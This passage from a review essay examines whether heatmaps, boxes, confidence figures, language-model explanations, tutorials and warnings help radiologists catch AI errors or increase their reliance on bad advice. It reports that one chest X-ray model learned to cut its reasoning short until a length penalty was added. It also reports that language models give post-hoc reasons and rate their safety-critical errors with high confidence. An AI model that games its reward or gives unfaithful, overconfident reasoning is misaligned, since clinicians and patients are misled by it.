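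Radiologists' trust in boxes was partly deserved. A box around a real fracture helps them see the fracture, and a box around healthy lung gives them a chance to notice that nothing is there. They seldom did, since they still got more than three quarters of the cases wrong when the AI's advice was wrong.

### A confidence figure with no information in it

The AI displayed a confidence level between 65% and 94% with each suggestion. The researchers chose this number at random, so advice with a higher number was no more likely to be right. They also matched the explanations to the confidence level. At 80% or above, the boxes fitted the abnormality closely and the example images were textbook cases. At lower levels, the boxes were looser and the example images were subtler.

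When the AI's advice was right, its stated confidence changed who benefited from boxes. Non-radiologists did better with boxes than with typical images only when confidence was high, and their odds of a correct answer were then about five times as high. Radiologists clearly did better with boxes only when confidence was low, and their odds were then about three times as high. Prinster's team suggests that boxes shown with high confidence especially swayed the non-radiologists, whereas radiologists were especially sceptical of typical images shown with low confidence.

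The number and the quality of the explanation always changed together, so either could be responsible. A radiologist may have rejected correct advice because the AI reported low confidence or because the example didn't look much like the disease. The interaction was barely statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.04), so I would not design a product around it without a replication.

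### What physicians' ratings missed

Physicians rated the usefulness of each piece of advice on a scale from −4 to 4. The kind of explanation did not significantly affect these ratings or physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses, though it clearly affected their accuracy. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of sleep medicine, takes this as evidence that explanations influence clinicians largely without their awareness.

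That goes further than the data. Each physician saw only one kind of explanation, so none could compare the two. Boxes also scored 0.35 points higher for usefulness, with a *p*-value of 0.07 before correction, so the ratings may reflect a slight preference for them. But a developer who relied on these ratings would have had little reason to choose boxes, and with the other kind of explanation physicians were 7.5 points less accurate when the advice was right.

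In Gaube's experiment, labelling advice as coming from AI raised radiologists' confidence in their diagnoses by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale, but did not significantly raise their accuracy. Arrows hardly changed anyone's confidence.

### Explanations that radiologists ask for

The ten radiologists in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* saw three kinds of explanation, one per case: a heatmap, a plot of general concepts the AI had supposedly learned, and a decision tree showing its rules for staging. Each radiologist staged the cancer alone, then saw the AI's recommendation, then the explanation. The recommendations and explanations were mock-ups based on a radiologist's reports.

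| Explanation | Median willingness to adopt (1–5) | Median usefulness (1–5) | Ranked first by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 5.0 | 3.5 | 6 of 9 |
| Plot of learned concepts | 4.5 | 4.0 | 1 of 9 |
| Decision tree | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2 of 9 |

The most popular explanation thus had the lowest median for usefulness. In interviews, the radiologists praised the heatmap because it was simple and fitted their usual way of working, but found it too shallow to explain a staging decision. The decision tree followed clinical reasoning more closely but took more effort.

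The plot was the least popular, partly because its format was unfamiliar. It also revealed a flaw in the AI, which seemed to rely on a crude measure of distance from the main tumour. Radiologists often blamed such flaws on the explanation instead of the AI. This is worrying if explanations are meant to expose errors, because the one that does so may get the worst reviews.

Explanations also rarely changed decisions. Each radiologist received one deliberately altered recommendation, but across roughly 30 cases only one staging changed after an explanation appeared. The researchers suggest that explanations added little because the recommendation alone often revealed which lesions the AI had detected.

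The ratings deserve some scepticism. The test of usefulness compared them with the lowest possible score, so even a 2 out of 5 counted in favour of explanations. The initials of all ten participants also match those of co-authors, who are not neutral judges of what the paper evaluates.

*Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 11 radiologists in Thailand who used AI for chest X-rays every day, along with 10 AI experts. The radiologists said the heatmap and the confidence level were the most essential features. Some also wanted reasons in words. Many preferred to read the image first and then switch on the AI's marks, much as they would ask for a second opinion.

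The interviewers asked specifically about heatmaps and confidence information, which may partly explain why both ranked highest. They also didn't show the radiologists a common interface, so each radiologist was thinking of the software they knew. One AI expert warned that a high confidence score doesn't guarantee that the heatmap is in the right place. One radiologist said that an explanation "makes it look more trustworthy and might make me trust it more", but the same would be true of a convincing explanation for wrong advice.

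Most of those interviewed thought that doctors trust AI too little more often than too much. The chest X-ray experiment suggests the opposite. Its physicians made 322 errors with wrong advice and 148 with right advice, although only a quarter of the advice was wrong. But at the same error rates, they would make more errors with right advice than with wrong advice if the AI were right more than about 87% of the time. Doctors in a clinic may therefore reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice, and still accept most of the bad advice they get.

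### A longer wish list from Sweden

*Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2024) surveyed Swedish breast radiologists in late 2021, and 47 of 105 replied. Of those, 53.2% said they would trust AI assessments to a high or somewhat high degree, 38.3% were unsure and 8.5% would trust them little. The survey did not define trust, and several respondents commented that their answer depended on the product or the difficulty of the case, which a single rating can't show.

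The radiologists also rated which information would help them decide how far to trust an AI's assessment.

| Information | Would help to a high or somewhat high degree |
|---|---|
| How the system keeps learning after installation | 83.0% |
| The data used to train it | 76.6% |
| How people labelled the training data | 74.5% |
| What in the image caused the risk score | 74.5% |
| Which professions helped develop it | 68.1% |
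| What would have to differ for another score | 59.6% |
| The underlying code or algorithms | 36.2% |

These radiologists valued information about the system as a whole at least as much as an explanation of the individual image. Such information could help them judge how reliable a product is likely to be, but not which mammograms it has misread. They could also ask for everything without spending time reading it, as they would have to in practice. Almost half had never used AI at work, so many of them were guessing what would help.

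About 30% of respondents saw little risk that breast radiologists would become overconfident in AI, nearly as many saw a substantial risk, and 42.6% were unsure. Commenters thought the risk was greater for inexperienced colleagues. That may be true of false alarms, but the experienced UK readers in Taib and colleagues' study still missed many more of the cancers that the AI failed to mark.

### Preference and performance

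For *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, not specifically radiologists. Of these, 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The physicians rated a box combined with a written report best for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. Yet half of them trusted false AI diagnoses. That figure covers all the tested explanations together, so it doesn't show whether the box and report were any better than the others at preventing misplaced trust.

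*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) reports experiments outside medicine in which people's stated trust and preferences also did not reliably predict how well they performed with the AI. It recommends using such ratings only alongside measures of performance.

Ratings are still worth collecting, because radiologists may not read an explanation they dislike. In the 2023 mammography experiment, for example, the chart of case attributes went mostly unread. The PET-CT radiologists proposed a compromise, with a simple explanation by default and a deeper one for complex cases. But a radiologist has to suspect a problem before opening the deeper explanation, and a case the AI gets wrong may look simple.

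## Do written explanations from language models help or mislead?

A large language model, software that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, can generate written reasons for a diagnosis, while heatmaps and boxes point to part of an image. In an experiment with 101 radiologists, step-by-step reasons improved accuracy, but the radiologists who saw them were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses than those who saw a plain answer.

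### Reasons a radiologist can check

A heatmap may show that a spot in the lung influenced the AI's output, while a written explanation can state that the spot has a smooth margin and that this makes cancer less likely. The radiologist can check the description of the margin against the image and the claim about cancer against medical knowledge, so a written explanation offers more chances to catch an error than a heatmap does.

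Language models write just as fluently when they are wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) includes an example about a woman with a mass in one eye and further masses in her liver. OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly diagnosed a melanoma of the eye that had spread. One of its reasons, under the heading "Pathological Confirmation", was that surgeons had removed the eye to obtain tissue. But the case description gave no result from that tissue, so the surgery did not confirm the diagnosis.

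Readers can't rely on a model's stated confidence to flag its errors either. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested models that explain radiology to patients and rate their own confidence. Most of their safety-critical errors came with a confidence rating of at least 8 out of 10, including 61.5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 100% of Grok's.

The text also does not necessarily describe how the model reached its answer. In the melanoma example, GPT-4 named the diagnosis in its first sentence and gave its reasons afterwards. Because a language model writes its text in order, those reasons cannot have contributed to the diagnosis.

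The chipmaker NVIDIA trained a model specifically to reason about chest X-rays, which Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, describe. Another language model first rewrote about 100,000 finished hospital reports so that they sounded like a radiologist thinking aloud. The new model learned from these texts and then practised on X-rays with known findings. In this second stage, its score for each attempt was

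*r* = *r*<sub>cor</sub> × *r*<sub>fmt</sub> + *r*<sub>len</sub>

*r*<sub>cor</sub> measures the overlap between the model's list of abnormalities and the true list, and *r*<sub>fmt</sub> is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 otherwise. The last term, *r*<sub>len</sub>, penalizes texts shorter than 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The developers added this penalty because without it the model quickly learned to cut its reasoning short once the list was right, which suggests that it often didn't need the text to find the abnormalities. The score doesn't measure whether the reasoning is true, although Myronenko and colleagues call the explanations "faithful".

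### Three ways to present a diagnosis

The 101 radiologists in Spitzer's study worked in the United States and averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two real CT or MRI images, and typed a diagnosis in their own words. The cases came from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One randomly chosen group of 24 had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output, with its mistakes uncorrected, as a plain answer, as a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or as a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

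| | Plain answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4's diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Gain over no AI, in percentage points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| 95% interval for the gain | −1.8 to 11.8 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 5.3 to 19.2 |
| Followed right diagnoses | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed wrong diagnoses | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

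The ranges in the last two rows cover both correct and flawed GPT-4 explanations. When a step-by-step diagnosis was wrong, its explanation was always wrong too.

Radiologists did worst with the list of five diagnoses when GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong. They usually adopted that diagnosis, even though the correct one was second on the list in three of the seven cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop considering other diagnoses. However, the seven cases were not the same ones GPT-4 got wrong in the other formats, and some of the errors may have been harder to detect.

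### Where the gain came from

The step-by-step group beat the plain-answer group by 7.2 points (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2), but radiologists followed 30% of wrong step-by-step diagnoses and, pooling the two kinds of case, about 28% of wrong plain ones. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasons help physicians find and correct the model's errors. Their figures don't support that conclusion when step-by-step answers are compared with plain ones, though it may be true compared with the list.

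Part of the gain came from better advice, since the step-by-step prompt produced 16 correct diagnoses and the plain prompt 15. If the radiologists treated the extra case like the others, it accounts for roughly three or four of the 7.2 points. Most of the rest came from radiologists accepting correct diagnoses more often, about 92% of the time instead of 89%.

The researchers also tried to account for the difference in advice quality. After a statistical adjustment, the step-by-step group still had about 1.7 times the odds of a right answer. But when they kept only the cases where the advice was right in every format or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with steps and 89.6% with the plain answer, and the difference was not significant. The percentages imply that only eight cases were left, too few to show whether the steps themselves helped.

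The radiologists also may not have checked the reasoning closely. When a step-by-step explanation came with a correct diagnosis, they followed the diagnosis at nearly the same rate whether the reasoning was correct (90.8%) or flawed (94.0%). These percentages work out only if eight of the 16 correct diagnoses came with flawed reasoning. The flaws may have been minor, or the radiologists may have judged the diagnosis itself and given the reasoning little weight.

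Radiologists who rejected a wrong diagnosis did not always reach the right one, either. The step-by-step group rejected 70% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses, but Spitzer and colleagues report that the model alone outperformed every group of radiologists. If so, the step-by-step group was right on at most about 30% of the cases where GPT-4 was wrong.

The short answers fostered no more misplaced confidence than the step-by-step texts, although LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where several of the researchers work, announced that "short answers and unelaborated lists can foster misplaced confidence". The lists were also fairly elaborate, averaging 209 words compared with 189 for the step-by-step texts, so length alone doesn't prevent misplaced confidence. The radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the problem with the lists.

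### Good arguments for wrong diagnoses

If a better explanation makes any diagnosis more convincing, it should help when the diagnosis is right and harm when it is wrong. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study from Seoul, published in August 2026, that found this pattern. Ten readers judged 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions from one of two OpenAI models. GPT-5 worked from a radiologist's written description of the images and was right 76% of the time, while GPT-4o worked from the images and was right 27% of the time.

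Higher-quality explanations made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (1.71). If readers hypothetically rejected 15% of correct suggestions and accepted 30% of wrong ones to begin with, these odds ratios would change the rates to 12% and 42%. With an AI that is right 76% of the time, readers would wrongly reject about two fewer suggestions per 100 cases and wrongly accept about three more.

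One patient had a mass in the chest wall that was a solitary fibrous tumour. The AI suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer, with an explanation that scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers agreed. The case also shows a weakness of the study, which did not control the quality of the explanations. A good argument for a wrong diagnosis is easiest to write when the diagnosis fits the image, so the case may have misled readers as much as the text did. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give some readers a strong argument for a wrong diagnosis and others a weak argument for the same diagnosis.

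Higher expertise roughly halved readers' odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54), and greater confidence in their own reading also lowered them (0.80). AuntMinnie also attributes a rise in the AI's accuracy from 27% to 76% to the expert descriptions, but the two setups used different models, so the descriptions may account for only part of the increase.

Another problem arises when a language model works from written descriptions of scans. In the study covered by AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much*, 12 doctors described 40 real brain MRI scans in writing, and GPT-4.1 suggested diagnoses based on each doctor's description.

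| Readers (four in each group) | Right diagnosis among their top three, alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Neurology and neurosurgery residents | 43.2% | 62.6% |
| Radiology residents | 59.6% | 74.4% |
| Neuroradiologists | 83.1% | 87.5% |

The least experienced doctors gained the most, but they also gave the AI the poorest descriptions. With these doctors' input, GPT-4.1 and two other models were 63% to 67% accurate, compared with 79% to 84% with input from the neuroradiologists. If a doctor overlooks a finding and so leaves it out of the description, the model's explanation is based on the same incomplete evidence and can repeat the doctor's mistake while sounding like a second opinion.

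### Faster reports and satisfied readers

NVIDIA's developers tested their chest X-ray model on ten cases with two radiologists, who had each practiced for more than ten years. For each X-ray, the radiologists first dictated a report without AI, then saw only the AI's list of abnormalities, and finally saw the full reasoning. On abnormal X-rays, a report took about 5.5 minutes without AI and 2.5 minutes with the full reasoning. On normal X-rays, the times were almost the same.

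The reasoning may explain little of the time saved. By the last step, the radiologists were seeing the X-ray for the third time, and they had a finished report to copy and correct. The list of abnormalities came without a report. A fair test would offer the finished report with and without the reasoning.

The readers mostly agreed that the full reasoning improved their final decision and mostly disagreed that the list did. They also gave an average rating of about 4.7 out of 5 to the statement that the reasoning contained nothing speculative or unsupported, although in one case it mentioned a tube that wasn't there. Myronenko and colleagues report high agreement that the AI "did not bias me toward incorrect conclusions", but readers can't judge this well, because they would presumably have corrected any bias they noticed.

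### Evidence from other physicians

An early test suggested that explanations may make doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis. Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023), in *Deciphering Diagnoses*, gave three doctors written patient complaints and diagnoses. The doctors agreed with the diagnoses significantly more often when they came with explanations from a language model, though 5% to 30% of the model's outputs contained potential errors.

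In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a preprint from August, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 text-based multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with textbook and guideline passages it cited in place of written reasons. They judged whether each passage supported the answer, then answered again.

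Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. Readers can also use the published counts to separate the results by whether the AI was right.

| | Physicians right at first | Physicians right after seeing the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (644 decisions) | 73% | 90% |
| AI wrong (92 decisions) | 52% | 34% |

The AI was right in 87.5% of these decisions, so the physicians would have done better on average by copying it. With an AI this accurate, the gain in the first row easily outweighs the loss in the second.

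The loss depended on whether the physicians thought the sources supported the AI. When the AI was wrong and they had started out right, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions if no passage seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. Apparent support helped when the AI was right. Physicians who had started out wrong switched in 77% of decisions with such support and 34% without it.

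Chanda and colleagues describe this as a safety risk of citations. The numbers are small, and a physician who already doubted their first answer may have been more willing to see support in a passage. Nobody saw the AI's answer without sources, so the study can't show whether citations increased false reliance.

Wagner and Schlippe's survey, in which half the participants trusted false AI diagnoses, directly compared text with images. The 33 participants included about five medical students and only about four people in radiology. They saw one correct and one incorrect chest X-ray diagnosis with each of eight kinds of explanation, and one of each with no explanation. They rated a written report as more complete than a heatmap (3.24 against 2.03 out of 5), and a box with a report as more complete than either (3.91). Even with the box and report, 32% of the participants' own diagnoses were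 false and another 20% were partly false.

In one of the paper's examples, the AI's diagnosis is atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but the accompanying report describes a small pneumothorax (air around the lung) and otherwise clear lungs. A reader who compares the two can tell that something is wrong without looking at the X-ray.

### When the case is only a text

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, used ChatGPT to write 15 breast imaging cases, which two radiologists checked and corrected. Twenty radiology residents read the findings as text and saw an AI estimate of the cancer risk with a brief interpretation. The AI gave no reasons for its estimates, so the experiment tests risk estimates rather than explanations.

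Every case had one version with a correct estimate and one with a wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one version of each case, so the results don't depend on which cases were harder.

| Recommended the right next step | Right estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Ten advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

In cancer cases, the early-stage residents' accuracy fell from 92% with correct AI estimates to 48% with wrong ones. No group worked without estimates, so part of this gap may come from correct estimates helping them. The residents were less confident in the AI when its estimates were wrong, with a median rating of 3 out of 5 compared with 4 when they were correct, but many followed the wrong estimates anyway.

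Wrong estimates barely affected the advanced residents, whereas in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced readers got more than half of the cases wrong when the advice was wrong. The residents' task was easier because the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points and the text already described the findings. A resident who reads that a mass has an irregular margin only needs to know what that means, while a radiologist looking at a mammogram first has to decide whether the margin is irregular.

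| Study | Readers | What they had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists | Real images with a case description |
| Seoul chest imaging study | Readers with high or low expertise in chest imaging | Real images |
| Brain MRI study | Neuroradiologists, radiology residents and other residents | Real images |
| Myronenko and colleagues | Two radiologists | Real images |
| Wagner and Schlippe | Mostly physicians outside radiology | Real images |
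| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Radiology residents | Invented text cases |
| Chanda and colleagues | Physicians in dermatology | Text questions |
| Umerenkov and colleagues | Three doctors | Written complaints |

Radiologists may not need to check the images even when an experiment includes real ones. In Spitzer's melanoma example, the description already stated what the scans had shown, so a radiologist could judge GPT-4's reasons largely from the text. None of these experiments measured how often radiologists notice when a written explanation describes something the image doesn't show.

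## Can briefing, training or framing set the right attitude towards the AI?

Attitudinal priming happens before the first image, whereas heatmaps, boxes and written reasons come with each piece of advice. In the 2023 mammography experiment, videos about the promise of AI, its pitfalls or both made no significant difference to readers' errors. Besides giving general messages like these, a hospital can shape attitudes by labelling the source of the advice, teaching radiologists where a particular product fails, or changing what is at stake when they disagree with it.

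These four interventions probably work in different ways. General messages and labels may change how much a reader trusts the AI, but they give no information about the image on the screen. Training on a specific product could help a reader recognize the kind of case it gets wrong. Changing the stakes can affect decisions even if the reader's opinion of the AI stays the same.

### Two tutorials for a lung nodule AI

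The Dutch experiment with lung CT scans tested instruction on a particular AI product. Ewals and colleagues recruited 16 radiologists, one nuclear radiologist and three residents. Everyone took a tutorial on the AI's capabilities and common pitfalls, with three example scans showing obvious cancers, false alarms and nodules the AI had missed. Half took an "informative" version, which they followed step by step. The other half took a "reflective" version, which added four questions about the AI and gave feedback on the answers.

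Each participant then assessed seven scans, first alone and then with the AI. Half the participants saw plain output, which marked the nodules, classified each as benign or malignant and gave a confidence level. The others also saw an explanation listing each nodule's diameter, solidity, margin and location. With two tutorials and two kinds of output, there were four groups of five people.

To measure understanding, the researchers asked participants 11 questions about what the AI could and couldn't do. The average score rose from 5.7 before the tutorial to 8.6 after it. Scores improved significantly with both versions of the tutorial, and the extra questions in the reflective version made no significant difference. Scores did not rise further while participants practised with the AI on seven scans. The gain may partly reflect short-term memory, because participants answered the questionnaire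 again right after the tutorial.

Neither tutorial significantly changed stated trust, which the researchers measured with 12 statements such as "This model is trustworthy". After the seven scans, trust had fallen significantly in the group with explanations (*P* = .02) but not in the group with plain output. These two changes also differed significantly from each other (*P* = .03).

Ewals and colleagues had expected explanations to raise trust, but it fell. Comments from participants suggested that this was because some had noticed the AI giving different malignancy predictions for nodules with similar listed characteristics. They most wanted to know why the predictions differed, and the explanation left this out. The researchers add that the loss of trust may have been appropriate, because the AI's performance may really have been inconsistent.

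Another possible reason is that the AI hadn't produced the lists of characteristics. Two expert radiologists had written them, while the AI had made its predictions from the scans. Two nodules with the same listed diameter and margin could therefore still differ in some way that the AI had detected. The mismatch may have come from an unfaithful explanation rather than an inconsistent AI, but participants couldn't tell because they believed the AI had produced the lists.

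| What participants revised after seeing the AI's output | Revised, out of 140 assessments | Most common direction |
|---|---|---|
| Number of nodules | 27 | Added nodules (23) |
| Probability of malignancy | 32 | Raised it (24) |
| Follow-up advice | 12 | Recommended earlier follow-up (8) |

Neither the tutorial nor the kind of output significantly affected how often participants revised their assessments. The AI helped slightly, with correct follow-up advice rising from 94 to 100 of the 140 assessments. Seven revisions corrected a mistake and one introduced a mistake. But all seven patients had lung cancer, so greater suspicion was usually right, and the experiment can't show whether a tutorial helps radiologists clear a healthy patient whom the AI has flagged.

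The study also had no group without a tutorial. The researchers compared two tutorials, one with four more questions than the other, and found no difference in revisions. This doesn't show that teaching radiologists about an AI leaves their reliance on it unchanged.

Even the comparison between the tutorials was weak. Ewals and colleagues planned for a very large difference, such as 30% of assessments revised in one group and 10% in another. They calculated that detecting it would take 124 assessments, assuming that assessments by the same person were hardly more alike than assessments by different people. But differences between participants accounted for about 20% of the variation in whether they revised the probability of malignancy. With seven scans per participant, 140 assessments therefore provide about as much information as 140 / (1 + 6 × 0.2), or 64, independent ones. The experiment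 could have missed even the large difference it was designed to find. With only five people in a group, one unusually stubborn or trusting participant can also noticeably change the group's result.

Participants said they wanted to know more about the data used to train and validate the AI, information the Swedish breast radiologists also rated highly. Participants also found the AI's confidence figures hard to interpret. A better tutorial might have changed their decisions more, but this has not been tested.

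### The same advice from an AI or a colleague

Labels are easier to study because researchers can change the name on the advice and leave everything else the same. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Do as AI say*, with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who diagnosed eight chest X-rays. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two, chosen at random. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half of the participants read that it came from "CHEST-AI", a well-trained AI model, and half that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both sources were described as having a performance record on par with experts in the field.

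The radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from an AI (*p* = 0.001). The rating combined agreement with the advice, its usefulness, trust in the source and willingness to consult it again. The label made no significant difference to the other physicians' ratings or to either group's diagnostic accuracy.

The radiologists' attitude to the advice changed, but the experiment detected no change in their diagnoses. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings may not have reflected the radiologists' real opinions. Someone who feels expected to be sceptical of AI can rate its advice lower and still accept the diagnosis.

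The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of labels on accuracy. Radiologists rejected the wrong advice about half of the time, and a rough calculation from the published statistical model gives a confidence interval wide enough to include a rise from 50% to nearly 70% under one of the two labels. The scoring was also generous, since it counted any disagreement with wrong advice as a correct diagnosis, even if the physician's own diagnosis was also wrong.

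Gaube and colleagues' results for radiologists provide little evidence for their conclusion that some physicians are consistently susceptible to wrong advice, which would suggest that a hospital could identify and train these physicians. Of the radiologists, 28% accepted both pieces of wrong advice they received, 28% rejected both, and 44% accepted one. These shares are close to the 25%, 25% and 50% expected if every radiologist had a 50% chance of accepting each piece. If no consistently susceptible group exists, that could also explain why none of the traits the researchers measured, such as experience and attitude to AI, predicted who was susceptible.

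*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* found that the AI label raised radiologists' confidence in their own diagnoses. This doesn't contradict the result above, which concerns how radiologists rated the advice. In both experiments, radiologists' answers to the rating questions differed between conditions, but their diagnostic accuracy was about the same.

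An AI and a colleague also make different mistakes in practice. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed an AI with second readers who followed a human. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had made that reading. The second readers may have been more suspicious of the AI, or its errors may have been easier to spot. A labelling experiment can separate these explanations because the errors are the same under both labels. In theirs, Gaube and colleagues found no clear sign of extra suspicion in the diagnoses. Although the second readers were better at correcting the AI, final accuracy was lower after an AI reading (80.8%) than after a human one (85.0%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen setting.

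### AI results that stay in the patient's file

Radiologists who overrule an AI may worry about how this will look if they are wrong. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested whether it matters if the AI's result stays on record. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan for possible lung cancer. They had no AI in the first session. In the next two, the experimenter told them either that the AI's results would be saved in the patient's file or that they would be deleted. In the last session, they were again told the results would be saved, and the AI also drew a box around anything it flagged as abnormal.

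The AI was fake, and the researchers had chosen its results so that it missed four cancers, raised eight false alarms and was right about the other 78 X-rays. They excluded one radiologist from the analysis for partly seeing through the cover story and not noticing the difference between saving and deleting.

| Session | Cancers missed, when the AI missed them | False alarms, when the AI raised them |
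|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI results saved | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI results deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI results saved, with boxes | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong advice had a large effect in every session with AI. Deleting the AI's results reduced this effect by about a sixth for false alarms and a fifth for missed cancers. Only the reduction for false alarms was statistically significant (*p* = 0.03, compared with 0.13 for missed cancers). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with an AI whose result is on file seems safer to radiologists in case of a later lawsuit.

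That explanation makes sense, but the evidence for it is weak. Five radiologists each reading eight X-rays make 40 decisions, and the difference of 5.5 percentage points corresponds to about two of them. In a simple paired comparison, two more errors in one session than in the other would not be close to statistically significant. The published percentages come from a statistical model and don't translate exactly into counts, but a *p*-value of 0.03 still looks too small for so few decisions.

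The effect could also be larger in practice than in this experiment. The radiologists knew they were taking part in research, and nobody could sue them over a sham file. A radiologist who expects a lawyer to read the file may feel much more pressure to agree with the AI. But radiologists who feel freer to disagree may also reject correct advice more often, which would offset some of the benefit.

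Bernstein and colleagues credit the boxes with reducing missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7%. The AI drew no box on the X-rays where it missed a cancer, so the boxes could have helped there only indirectly. The researchers suggest that the boxes reduced the effort radiologists spent on other X-rays, leaving them more energy to search the ones marked normal. But the session with boxes always came last, so radiologists may have done better because they had already seen every X-ray three times. The order of the other two AI sessions varied between radiologists, which makes the comparison between saving and deleting fairer.

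### Twenty hours of training in AI

A course in AI literacy lasts longer than a tutorial but usually covers AI in general. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial of automation bias in 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians were not specifically radiologists, and they worked on written cases without having to interpret images themselves.

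Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. One group's recommendations were error-free, while the researchers had inserted errors into three of the other group's six. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively.

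The averages understate the harm from flawed recommendations, because half of the recommendations in the second group had no errors. If physicians in both groups did equally well on the cases without errors, the flawed recommendations lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points on the other cases.

The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead physicians after a 20-hour course. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost 20 points instead of 14, or they might have lost the same 14. To measure the course's effect, researchers would need to randomly assign physicians to take it before or after the test.

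Experience with AI doesn't seem to protect clinicians much either. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), AI advice lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points among 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and by 9 points among 78 who had. The experienced group may also differ in age, specialty or interest in technology, so even this 3-point difference may not be due to their experience.

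General courses may leave out what a radiologist most needs to know. Learning that language models sometimes invent facts doesn't teach a physician which diagnoses a particular model gets wrong. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* recommends showing radiologists real patient images on which an AI did well or badly, and cites a similar request from the UK's Royal College of Radiologists. Gaube and colleagues propose a calibration phase in which physicians work through selected test cases before using a new product. The example scans in the Dutch tutorial were a small version of this.

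### Warnings and stated accuracy

A warning is easier to give than a course, but a mild one may have no effect. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) had people search mammograms for cancer with computer-aided detection (CAD) software. In the first experiment, telling participants beforehand about either the benefits or the drawbacks of CAD made no difference to over-reliance. In the second, the researchers gave stronger warnings and instructions about the drawbacks, and over-reliance fell. They found a similar effect in a third experiment, where cancers were rarer.

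The first result resembles the null result for the videos, and the other two suggest that a stronger message might have worked better. But the abstract doesn't identify the participants as radiologists, who may respond differently because they have their own routines for searching an image. The stronger message also combined a warning with instructions, so people may have searched more carefully because the researchers told them to, without thinking any less of the software.

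*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites four papers in which over-reliance on CAD depends on what people are told about it or how it is presented. Kunar is an author of all four, so an independent replication would be valuable. In the paper's own experiments, false but plausible feedback about participants' error rates reduced their tendency to miss rare targets.

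Feedback of this kind changes how people see themselves, which may matter as much as how they see the AI. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the inexperienced radiologists rated the AI far above themselves. A warning about the AI doesn't address how they see themselves. Telling them that they make many mistakes could make them search harder, but it could also make them defer to the AI even more.

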